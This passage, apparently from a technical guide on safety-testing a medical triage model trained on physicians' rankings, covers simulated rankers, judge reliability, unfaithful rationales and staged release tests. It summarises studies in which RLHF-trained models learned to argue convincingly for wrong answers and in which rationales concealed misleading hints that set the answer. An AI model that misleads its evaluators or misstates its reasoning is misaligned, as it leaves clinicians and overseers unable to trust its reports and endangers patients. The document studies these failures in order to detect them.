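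A simulated ranker can also be too consistent. The team repeated the experiment with a single GPT-4 annotator that always gave the same answer to the same question. The win rate kept rising, whereas with human preferences and with the 13 noisy annotators it rose at first and then fell because of over-optimization. A developer who relied on the single annotator would have greatly overestimated how long the model could usefully train, and would have ranked best-of-1,024 well above PPO, contrary to the human results.

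In further experiments, the random flips mattered more than the number of annotators. Using all 13 annotators without flips did not reproduce the decline, while using the single GPT-4 annotator with flips appeared to. This is probably because a reward model can match a perfectly consistent annotator very closely, which leaves few errors for the language model to exploit.

The team chose the 25 percent flip rate by trying 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent and taking the smallest that produced over-optimization, not by measuring people. The simulation therefore shows that noise can cause the decline, but it did not predict the decline independently. Training on the single GPT-4 annotator's preferences produced a better model, which won 50 percent of comparisons when people judged it. So a developer may need one simulated ranker to study the training process and another to produce a good model.

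All of this concerns simple, single-turn requests, such as explaining the causes of the Great Depression or suggesting toys for children. Dubois and colleagues also checked their test instructions against 200 real user requests, after leaving out unsafe ones. Their crowdworkers were not experts, and all the models they trained started from LLaMA 7B. Physicians may disagree in different ways than crowdworkers do, and a method that improves general helpfulness may do little for rare emergencies.

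A medical version of the experiment is affordable. The developers would train the same three or four methods, including DPO, once on physicians' rankings and once on simulated rankings of the same pairs. Physicians who hadn't done the ranking would then compare the resulting models and count severe failures. A dataset the size of ClinAlign's, which cost about $15,000 in physicians' time, would probably be enough for a first test. If the same method performed best with both sets of rankings, the developers could use simulated rankings more confidently for similar decisions later.

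### How closely language-model judges match physicians

A language model that imitates crowdworkers well may still be a poor substitute for a physician. The most direct evidence concerns GPT-4.1, which grades replies against HealthBench's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that GPT-4.1's macro F1-score against physicians' judgments, the average of the F1-scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, and both rates were between 55 and 75 percent.

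A grader can get a score like this and still miss many failures, because most criteria in the data are met. Suppose, for illustration, that physicians mark 770 of 1,000 criteria as met and 230 as not met. A grader that makes 103 mistakes in each direction has a macro F1-score of about 0.71 and agrees with the physicians 79 percent of the time, but it misses 45 percent of the failures. Developers should therefore ask for the grader's detection rate on failures, especially dangerous ones.

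*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that Bedi and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between a jury of language models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. Both values are low, and the jury's small lead doesn't show that it has more medical knowledge. Each clinician's scores contain random variation, while a jury averages much of its own variation away. A jury that had learned the clinicians' average opinion would therefore agree with one clinician better than a second clinician does. It would also reproduce any error that most of the clinicians make.

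Developers sometimes compare several judge models, which is cheaper than comparing them with physicians. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which models question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. Four judges reviewed eight models' transcripts from 50 cases and decided whether each model had asked about every topic that clinicians considered essential. The eight models ranked in broadly the same order under each judge. Three judges put GPT-6 Astra first or tied for first, while the fourth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, put Claude Opus 5.5 first.

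This is reassuring about one narrow task, checking whether a model asked about allergies. That is easy to see in a transcript, and the judges did not score the diagnosis, the required tests or the other conditions for passing a case. Deciding whether advice is safe is much harder. Even complete agreement among the four judges would not have shown that they were right, because no physician scored the same transcripts. With only 50 cases, a change in one case moves a model's score by two percentage points, which can be enough to change the leader.

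Asking a language model to act as a physician doesn't reliably make it behave more like one. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical language models one-sentence roles, such as emergency physician, emergency nurse or helpful assistant, and had them triage 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke and 201 routine cases. The emergency roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points but often lowered it by about 10 points on the routine cases. Telling the models to be a "cautious" or "bold" physician had no consistent effect. Two of them sent slightly more patients to emergency care when told to be bold than when told to be cautious.

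These experiments tested models that handle patients' questions, not models that rank answers, but they are still a warning for anyone who builds a simulated ranker by telling a model that it is a doctor. Patients use the general practices' triage form mostly for routine problems, so a ranker told that it is an emergency physician could well rank answers by the wrong priorities.

Abdullahi and colleagues also had three language models rank the answers that different roles produced. The models barely agreed on which role was best (kappa between 0 and 0.1), although medical roles ranked higher on average for safety. To compare the models with clinicians, the team selected 50 safety cases in which all three models had agreed, half with a medical role's answer ranked higher and half with a non-medical role's. Three clinicians from the research team then chose between the two answers in each case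 without knowing their source.

When the clinicians were at least 50 percent confident, they chose the medical role's answer 77.5 percent of the time. The team takes this as support for the judges, since both groups favored medical roles, but the judges had favored them in exactly half of these cases. If the clinicians' confident answers were spread evenly over the two halves, they agreed with the judges at most 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges were also unanimous in these cases, so agreement on ordinary cases would probably be lower.

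The clinicians' agreement with one another was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.43, but it was measured on only 16 safety responses. When they judged the quality of the models' reasoning, a second task, they had little confidence in 95.9 percent of their choices. A language-model judge therefore has no reliable standard to match on that task, even if the developers consult more physicians.

Language-model judges therefore seem good enough to compare models on simple written criteria and to flag answers for physicians to review. They could also find some dangers that physicians overlook, since fatigue doesn't affect a judge with access to a drug reference. But average agreement with physicians doesn't show how often a judge detects a rare and serious error. The developers can measure that by giving the judge the same planted errors as the physicians.

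### A dry run with a known answer

Simulation is most useful before physicians rank anything. In a dry run, developers replace the physicians with a programmed ranker, leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged, and check whether the pipeline recovers the ranker's preferences.

Suppose the program prefers one answer to another 90 percent of the time, and the developers then flip 25 percent of its choices. The preferred answer now wins when the program chose it and the label stayed the same, or when the program chose the other answer and the label was flipped:

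0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

When 25 percent of rankings are flipped, a true preference of 90 percent appears as 70 percent. More generally, a preference p appears as f + (1 − 2f)p, where f is the flip rate. Flips shrink the apparent difference between two answers but preserve their order as long as f is below 50 percent. The table shows how 25 percent flips change the reward gap, which is the log-odds of the preference. It also shows roughly how many comparisons developers need for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the preference from an even split at the usual 5 percent significance level.

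| True preference | Appears as | True reward gap | Apparent reward gap | Comparisons without flips | Comparisons with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 | about 10 | about 50 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.10 | 0.51 | about 30 | about 120 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 | about 190 | about 780 |

Flipping 25 percent of comparisons at random roughly quadruples the number needed, because it halves each preference's difference from 50 percent. It also hides how bad the worst answers are, because no preference can appear stronger than 75 percent, a gap of 1.10. An answer that almost everyone rejects, such as ibuprofen for the man on warfarin, then receives a similar penalty to one that most people merely dislike. If 99 percent reject the first and 90 percent reject the second, their true gaps are 4.60 and 2.20, but their apparent gaps are 1.07 and 0.85.

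If the developers know the flip rate, they can correct for it by replacing σ(d) in the reward model's loss with 0.25 + 0.5σ(d), where d is the difference between the two scores. With enough data, the fitted gap for the 90 percent preference should return to 2.20. The dry run is a good place to test the correction because the developers know what the gap should be, which they can't know for physicians' rankings.

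A complete dry run might go as follows:

1. The developers take real prompts and have the SFT model write several answers to each.
2. They write the programmed ranker's rule and record the true order of every set of answers.
3. The program ranks the answers, and a second program flips the chosen share of pairs.
4. The normal pipeline splits the data, trains the reward model and tunes the language model.
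5. The developers compare the reward model's order with the true order, and use the original rule to score the tuned model's answers.
6. They repeat the run with different flip rates, dataset sizes and random seeds.

The known order exposes mistakes that ordinary tests miss. If a programmer swaps the columns for the preferred and rejected answers, the reward model learns to give the worst answers the highest scores. Its accuracy on held-out pairs looks normal, because those pairs contain the same mistake. With physicians' rankings, the error might go unnoticed until someone read the tuned model's answers. In the dry run, the reward model puts the ibuprofen answer first, and the developers find the problem within an hour.

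The developers should also test the pipeline with a ranker that orders answers at random. These rankings contain no preferences to learn, so accuracy on held-out pairs should be close to 50 percent. If it is clearly higher, information is leaking from the training data into the test. For example, if one of the six pairs from each ranking is held out, a reward model that has memorized the other five could score 75 percent on random rankings.

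Noise also lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on held-out labels. If the better option in every pair is preferred 90 percent of the time and a quarter of the labels are then flipped, a perfect reward model matches only 70 percent of the held-out labels. A developer who didn't know this might keep adjusting a model that couldn't improve. Agreement with the true order is a better measure, since the same model matches it 100 percent.

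The flip rate should come from data on physicians as soon as possible. Someone with a settled preference who flips 25 percent of her choices would repeat an earlier choice 62.5 percent of the time, a little less than the 68 percent for the lay users who compared chatbot answers twice. People also change their minds more often when two answers are close, so a simulation that flips every pair at the same rate makes obvious dangers look harder to learn than they probably are.

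### A blind spot that every ranker shares

Random flips tend to cancel out as the developers add rankings, but an error that all the rankers share does not. The next dry run differs only in that it simulates rankers who are all unaware that ibuprofen is dangerous for patients on warfarin. They prefer it to paracetamol because they think it is better for a sore knee.

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 pairs of answers. In 50 of them, the patient takes warfarin and exactly one answer recommends ibuprofen. In every pair, the rankers' true preference for one answer is 90 percent, and 25 percent of rankings are flipped. In those 50 warfarin pairs, the rankers prefer the ibuprofen answer. Suppose also that the reward model learns the rankers' preferences perfectly.

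| Measure | 9,950 other pairs | 50 warfarin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two rankers agree | 58% | 58% |
| Reward model matches held-out rankings | 70% | 70% |
| Reward model matches the programmed order | 100% | 100% |
| Reward model puts the medically better answer first | 100% | 0% |

The pipeline reports only the first three measures, and they are identical for the two groups. The rankers are as consistent on warfarin as on everything else, and the reward model has learned their preferences exactly. Only the last row shows the danger, and that row requires medical knowledge from outside the simulation. Even with that knowledge, an overall average would hide the problem, because the reward model puts the better answer first in 99.5 percent of all pairs.

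Training then makes the dangerous answer more common. The apparent gap of 0.85 multiplies its odds by exp(0.85/β), or about 4,900 when β is 0.1. If the SFT model recommended ibuprofen to 10 percent of these patients, the ideal tuned model would recommend it to more than 99 percent. Suppose 200 of the practices' 200,000 messages a year come from patients on warfarin who ask about pain. The SFT model would draft about 20 dangerous replies, and the ideal tuned model nearly 200. Actual training would stop well short of this, but the average reward would rise along the way, and so would the win rate if the judges had the same blind spot.

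Adding more simulated rankers wouldn't correct a gap in knowledge that they all share. A thousand such rankers would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong preference. Rankers created by giving one language model different prompts may also be less independent than they seem. In AlpacaFarm, the underlying model was the largest source of variation between the 13 annotators, and annotators that used the same model clustered together. The simulated annotators also tended to prefer answers from their own model. Using models from several companies is better than rewording one model's prompt, but those models may have learned from many of the same texts.

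Simulated rankers can miss the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen for different reasons. The programmer may forget to write a rule for it, the language model may fail to apply information from its training data, or the physicians' flowchart may have no step for checking other medicines. In a dataset like PrivMedChat's, a physician may have recommended ibuprofen online before the patient mentioned warfarin, and the label would still mark the reply as preferred.

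Physicians can share blind spots too, so replacing the simulated rankers with physicians may not solve the problem. The developers need a source that doesn't depend on either group's preferences. For drug interactions, they can take a list from a drug reference, write a matched pair of answers for each serious interaction, and count how often the reward model and the tuned model choose the safe one. This tests only the interactions on the list. Clinicians have to read new cases to find dangers that aren't in any table, such as a head injury that a patient mentions in passing.

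### What evidence each claim needs

Simulation belongs in the safety case despite this limit. At AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices, 1,000 simulated labels cost $6, while 1,000 physician labels in ClinAlign cost about $720, including the physicians' review of the grading criteria. Developers can also repeat a simulated experiment with 20 random seeds or include thousands of rare emergencies, either of which would be unreasonable to ask of a panel of physicians. Some faults are easier to find in a simulation than in real data because the simulation's true order is known. Developers who don't test their pipeline in simulation first risk wasting hundreds of hours of physicians' work if it reverses the labels.

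The results support some claims much better than others, and a safety case should say which rankings lie behind each one.

| Claim | What simulation can contribute | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The code works | Nearly all the evidence | The pipeline recovers a known order, finds nothing in random rankings, and does both with several random seeds |
| The pipeline tolerates noise | Results at each assumed flip rate | The same results at the rate at which physicians reverse their own choices, including on close and clear pairs |
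| One training method is better than another | A shortlist of methods and the likely point of over-optimization | A comparison of the shortlisted methods on the same physicians' rankings, with new settings for each |
| There are enough rankings | The expected accuracy for each dataset size, under stated assumptions | A pilot that measures how strong physicians' preferences are, how often they disagree and how many pairs contain a danger |
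| The rankings are clinically valid | A list of known errors that a simulated ranker misses | Rankings by vetted physicians on cases from the intended use, checked against guidelines and drug references |
| Patients are safe | Failures to fix before physicians test the model, but no limit on how often patients come to harm | Severe failures counted by independent physicians in new red-flag cases, tests with the nurses who use the drafts, and patient outcomes after release |

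## Testing for reasoning that is plausible but wrong

Counting severe failures tests a model's advice, but many medical models also write a rationale that explains how the facts lead to the answer. Researchers often call this a chain of thought. A nurse who is unsure about a draft will read the rationale and may change her mind because of it, so a fluent rationale can make a wrong answer look right. A right answer can also rest on faulty reasoning that would lead to a wrong answer for another patient.

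### Four drafts for one patient

Suppose the man on warfarin sends his message about the fall on the stairs, the blow to his head and the sore knee. He needs a hospital assessment today because he could be bleeding in the brain. The model could write any of these drafts:

| | Sound rationale | Unsound rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer: go to hospital today | Warfarin makes bleeding in the brain more likely after a blow to the head, and symptoms can start late. | Knee pain after a fall on stairs suggests a fracture, which needs an X-ray today. |
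| Wrong answer: rest at home and take paracetamol | Warfarin makes bleeding in the brain more likely after a blow to the head, and symptoms can start late. | He was well enough to write the next day, so a serious head injury is unlikely. Paracetamol is safer than ibuprofen with warfarin. |

If the draft mentions the risk of bleeding and still advises rest at home, an attentive nurse has a good chance of noticing the contradiction. The draft that calls a serious head injury unlikely has no such contradiction for her to notice, because its rationale supports its advice, and the part about paracetamol is true.

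The draft about a knee fracture would pass any test that grades only answers. But if the nurse phoned the man, heard that he was walking normally and cancelled the hospital visit, she would be following the rationale correctly and the result would be dangerous. The model is also likely to miss the next patient on warfarin who hits his head without hurting his knee.

A medically sound rationale can still misstate what determined the answer. Suppose a receptionist has added "urgent?" to the man's form, and the model marks every message that has this note as urgent. The model writes the correct sentence about warfarin and bleeding, but it would have called the same message routine without the note. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, and nobody can establish that just by reading the rationale.

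For a single draft, the nurse mainly needs true statements about her patient, however the model produced them, because she can check the warning about warfarin and act on it. But developers also read rationales to predict how the model will handle other patients, and an unfaithful rationale is no use for that.

### Why rankings can reward it

A physician can judge whether a rationale is coherent by reading it once, but checking whether it is true may require looking up a drug, rereading the patient's message and thinking about what is missing. MedArena's clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers, which leaves little time for these checks.

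Suppose a rationale has ten steps, one of them wrong, and a ranker has time to check two at random. She finds the error 20 percent of the time. If the rationale had five steps, she would find it 40 percent of the time. A longer rationale therefore makes an error harder to find, even if all the added steps are correct.

DPO can't isolate the wrong step either, because it trains on each answer as a whole. When physicians prefer a 300-word answer with one false statement, training favors the false statement along with the rest of the answer. An easy precaution is to have rankers compare the answers first without the rationales and then with them. If a ranker changes their choice after reading the rationales, a specialist should review the pair before it is used for training.

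### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

The best-known experiment on this problem is from outside medicine. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five freelancers then judged whether the story answers were correct, with three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students did the same for the programs, with ten minutes per program.

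RLHF barely improved correctness, but the evaluators approved more of the output. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
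| Story questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time on the tuned models' output, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. After RLHF, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Before RLHF, a model might defend one option at first and the other by the end, which made the mistake easy to spot.

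A later re-examination of the code weakens these results considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories very short. In about 86 to 88 percent of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

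Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three setups with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In the original training, it had fallen slightly while the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it can't be the only cause of the original decline. The researchers didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

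The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after RLHF, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the training setup is sound. Medical developers could easily have a similar bug. A ranking screen might show physicians only a summary of the patient's record, or a reward model's input limit might cut off the end of a long message, including the remark about the blow to the head. Developers should print the exact text that the rankers and the reward model receive, and check that it contains the facts needed to judge the answer.

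### The infertility-care study

The closest medical study is *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025). It used 8,201 patient records from 2020 to 2022 from one hospital in Chengdu, China. The model received a patient's age, hormone levels, scans and history. It had to give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, one of 11 treatment strategies, a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries, and the starting dose. It also had to explain its decisions.

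The team first trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model, OpenBioLLM, with SFT. The decisions in the training answers came from the hospital's physicians, but a language model wrote the rationales, guided by sample rationales for six cases that two experts had prepared. The team then compared this SFT model with three variants:

- The DPO version learned from pairs in which the hospital's answer was always preferred and the SFT model's answer always rejected. No physician ranked anything.
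- The GRPO version learned by reinforcement learning. Its reward depended only on the infertility type, strategy, regimen and dose, and the rationale earned nothing.
- The in-context learning (ICL) version was the SFT model with written treatment guidance in its prompt and no further training.

DPO and GRPO used a set of 1,678 cases, weighted towards rare treatments and those that the SFT model often confused.

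| Measure | SFT | ICL | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment strategy, accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation regimen, accuracy | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Diagnosis, at least one cause correct | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Diagnosis, all causes correct | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
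| Average error in starting dose, units | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

The GRPO model's average is less than half a percentage point higher than the SFT model's. On a test set of about 820 cases, it matched the recorded strategy in about 22 more cases than the SFT model and the recorded regimen in about 11 fewer. The team ran no significance tests on these figures, and they selected training cases for GRPO using the SFT model's output on both the training and test sets. If any of those test cases remained in the final test, the GRPO model's small lead may come partly from exposure to the answers.

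The results for rare treatments are even less certain. GRPO's F1-score for genetic testing of embryos for single-gene disorders rose from 56.0 to 76.9 percent, but it correctly identified only three more cases out of about 16. For the standard form of sperm injection, a much more common treatment, the score fell from 60.1 to 54.2 percent.

Specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing who or what had written each answer. They rated the SFT and GRPO answers from 1 to 5 and chose the best among those two and the hospital's original decision.

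| Physicians' judgment | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Clinical reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of the treatment plan | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Rated hallucinations | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The original decision won the remaining 22.7 percent. The differences in reasoning and feasibility were statistically significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.048 and 0.045, but they were small (Cohen's d of 0.22 and 0.25). Diagnosis accuracy did not differ significantly. (The unadjusted p-values differ slightly between the abstract and the text.)

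A win rate of 51.2 against 26.2 percent is compatible with a gap of about a tenth of a point, though it looks much more decisive. When someone has to pick a winner, even a slight advantage counts as a full win. If the differences in feasibility follow a normal curve, a d of 0.25 means that the SFT answer is better in about 60 percent of cases. SFT won 66 percent of the choices that went to one of the two models.

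Liu and colleagues suggest that the GRPO model's rationales became worse because the reward didn't depend on them. This is a reasonable explanation, since the reward didn't penalize broken reasoning that ended in the right treatment. The SFT model's rationales were clearer, but it had learned to imitate another language model's explanations of treatments that physicians had chosen, not the physicians' own reasoning. The reviewers' ratings show that these explanations read well to specialists, but not that they were faithful.

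The study also doesn't prove that the physicians were fooled. They could have had good reasons to prefer a feasible plan despite an invented detail, because the hallucination rating also covered irrelevant information. A safety case would need data on how many of those hallucinations could have changed the treatment. The physicians didn't see whether the treatments worked, so their preference for the models' plans over their colleagues' original decisions isn't evidence of better care.

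The blind review did not include DPO, so there is no evidence here of what physicians would have thought of its rationales. Its sharp drop in diagnostic accuracy is still a reason to test it carefully. The study covers one hospital, one small model and one field of medicine in which several treatments are often acceptable, so its results may not carry over to triage.

### Marking the reasoning step by step

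An overall score for reasoning can't show which statement is wrong. For the triage model, the developers could split each rationale into numbered steps and have a physician mark every step as true, false or impossible to tell. She would also note any step that doesn't follow from earlier steps and any decisive fact the rationale leaves out. She would see the patient's message but not the final advice, because knowing that the advice is right might make her lenient about the argument. A second physician would grade the advice without seeing the rationale.

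These invented results are for 300 red-flag cases:

| | Sound rationale | Unsound rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 246 | 30 |
| Wrong answer | 6 | 18 |

The model is right in 92 percent of cases, but 30 of its 276 right answers rest on unsound reasoning. The developers should look for a shared cause in those 30, such as sending people to hospital for the wrong injury, and write new cases in which that reasoning leads to the wrong answer.

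The 24 wrong answers need one more test, in which other physicians read them with their rationales, at the speed of ordinary work, and say whether they would accept the advice. The developers repeat the test with the SFT model's answers and compare the models only on cases that both get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. If physicians accept more of the tuned model's errors than the SFT model's, preference training has made errors harder to catch, even if it has also made them less common.

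Each type of error needs a precise definition. Liu and colleagues found hallucinations in 15 to 19 percent of ratings, while in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* five physicians flagged invented facts in at most 1 of 150 ratings for each model. The studies used different models and tasks, but part of the gap may come from whether irrelevant statements count as hallucinations.

### Changing one decisive fact

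To test whether a rationale depends on the facts it mentions, the developers change one fact and run the model again. In the man's message, they replace "banged my head" with "banged my elbow". The advice should change from a hospital assessment today to something less urgent, and the warning about bleeding in the brain should disappear.

| | Rationale changes | Rationale stays the same |
|---|---|---|
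| Answer changes | The expected result, if the new answer is right | The stated reasons don't explain the answer |
| Answer stays the same | The model registered the fact but didn't use it | The model probably overlooked the fact |

The developers also need control edits that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing the left knee to the right. And they should run some messages twice without any edit, because many models vary their answers at random. If 5 percent of answers change on a plain rerun, a 7 percent change after an edit is weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

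In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions after changing patients' age or sex, swapping words such as "mild" and "severe" for their opposites, or negating clinical findings. Averaged over the 11 models whose rationales they could read, the rationale didn't mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same in 72.9 percent of cases. For example, when a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to ask about chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug.

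This rate is less alarming than it sounds because in most cases there was no reason to change the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. A good physician might also not mention a detail that doesn't affect her decision. A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good reasoning, since Meditron-7B had the lowest rate in the audit, 26 percent, but answered only 24 percent of the questions correctly.

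The audit's other results are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues deleted, reordered or corrupted parts of the models' rationales and had the models continue from there. Accuracy barely changed, and it didn't fall when they stopped asking for rationales. The models apparently didn't need their written reasoning to answer these questions. But many exam questions test recall, and most of the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may depend more on their reasoning in difficult cases. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier research suggests that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the rationale. Developers therefore have to measure it on their own task.

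For a safety test, clinicians should confirm in advance that each edit changes the right answer. Some edits should also make the message implausible, such as a warfarin dose a hundred times too high, and the model should then question the information. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models reports of clinical trials in which they had replaced the real treatments with invented words or toxic substances. The models overwhelmingly accepted this evidence and gave confident answers without caveats, which were dangerous because they followed the evidence closely.

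### Planting a misleading hint

A hint test checks whether something irrelevant can determine a model's answer without appearing in its rationale. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* describes such a test of three commercial models from 2025, using 100 exam questions. The researchers added a sentence to each question, stating that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
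|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Mentioning the hint did not prevent errors, since Claude followed the wrong hint more often than ChatGPT. The test was extreme, because a flat statement that option B is correct resembles an instruction from the user. For triage, more natural hints would be a patient's remark that "it's probably nothing" or a receptionist's note marking the message as routine. The developers run each red-flag message with and without the hint and count how often the hint lowers the urgency rating. They then check how many of the affected rationales mention the hint.

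The same researchers also removed facts from the questions, one at a time, to test whether the models' answers depended on the evidence quoted in their rationales. Removing a fact changed the answer only about 10 percent of the time. This is a lower bound on how much the facts mattered, because a diagnosis supported by four findings may still hold when any one of them is removed.

They also conclude that removing facts helped the models more often than it harmed them, but the results don't support this. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models. They compare the share of removals that spoiled a right answer with the share that corrected a wrong one, and ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones. A few corrections among those eight can be a larger percentage than many more spoiled answers among the 92.

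### Checking references at the source

A reference makes a rationale look verifiable, but someone still has to check the reference. A reviewer finds the cited passage and decides whether it supports the statement, applies to this patient and is still current. The reviewer should do this without knowing whether the model's answer is right.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often the sources cited by their system, CORA, supported its answers to dermatology questions. CORA finds these sources by searching guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians judged that 60.6 percent of the cited sources supported the answer. For 80.2 percent of the questions, at least one source supported the answer, and CORA answered 92.9 percent of those questions correctly. When no source supported the answer, CORA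 was correct 65.8 percent of the time.

Supporting references are therefore a useful sign that an answer is correct, but about 7 percent of the answers that had one were still wrong. The draft for the man on warfarin could correctly cite a guideline on knee injuries and still miss his head injury. Checking the reference would not reveal that omission, so physicians have to look for missing facts separately.

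### Do clinicians catch the wrong advice?

Chanda and colleagues also tested how CORA affected physicians' answers. The 46 physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their answers. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. This doesn't prove that the references misled them. The physicians rated the sources after reading CORA's answer, so those it had already convinced may have rated the sources generously. The study also had no randomized comparison between answers with and without references.

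The triage model's developers plan to have the nurse record an urgency level before the draft appears. CORA's physicians also committed to an answer first, and many still changed it. Recording the nurse's first judgment lets the developers see when a draft changes it, but doesn't stop the change.

Suppose the model misses 1 red flag in 100 and nurses resist its wrong advice 35 percent of the time, as these physicians did when a source seemed to support it. About 1 red flag in 150 would then go undetected, compared with 1 in 1,000 if nurses caught nine out of ten misses. The 35 percent rate comes from only 23 decisions and has a confidence interval of 17 to 53 percent, so the result could be anywhere between about 1 in 120 and 1 in 210.

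Experiments without written rationales give very different results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Real systems may make fewer errors, and readers may treat them differently.

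A randomized crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had more encouraging results. Pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI predictions, and the prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm. That is 0.2 percent of all observations but 10 percent of those with a wrong prediction, and the second figure is the better measure of how well a human check works.

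Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help clinicians catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. A long rationale could therefore increase deference. A short one that quotes the patient's own words would be quick to check, but clinicians still couldn't tell from the quotations what the model had left out.

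The triage developers can test this directly. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a 2025 trial of automation bias, describes randomly assigning physicians to two groups and having assessors grade their diagnoses without knowing which group each physician was in. For the triage model, both groups of nurses would see the same drafts, some of them wrong, but only one group would see the rationales. If nurses catch 60 percent of the wrong drafts without a rationale and 40 percent with one, the developers need about 95 wrong drafts per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They need more if each nurse reviews several, because one nurse's judgments aren't independent.

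The wrong drafts should come from the tuned model wherever possible, because errors that developers write by hand may be easier to spot than those that remain after training on physicians' preferences.

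## Testing the tuned model before and after release

Developers should begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and move towards patients only when the model passes. A trial with nurses comes late because it takes up clinicians' time and exposes any real patients involved to the model's errors.

| Test | Question | Continue if |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the SFT model | Did preference training add dangerous drafts? | Any increase is smaller than a margin fixed in advance |
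| Harm-focused benchmarks | How often does the advice omit something essential or recommend something harmful? | Failures on urgent and on routine cases stay within separate limits |
| Adversarial testing | Does the advice become dangerous under pressure, or only on some runs? | Every severe failure has a control that also works on new cases |
| Silent running | How does the model do on live messages? | The upper bound on dangerous drafts is within the safety claim |
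| Supervised trial | What happens to patients when nurses use the drafts? | Patients do no worse, within a fixed margin |
| Limited release | Do the results hold at ordinary speed, without extra supervision? | Audits find no more failures than the trial did |
| Monitoring | Has anything changed since release? | No alarm limit is crossed; otherwise the practices switch the model off |

If the model fails a test, the developers retrain it or narrow its intended use. They then repeat all the tests with new cases.

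### Showing that training did no harm

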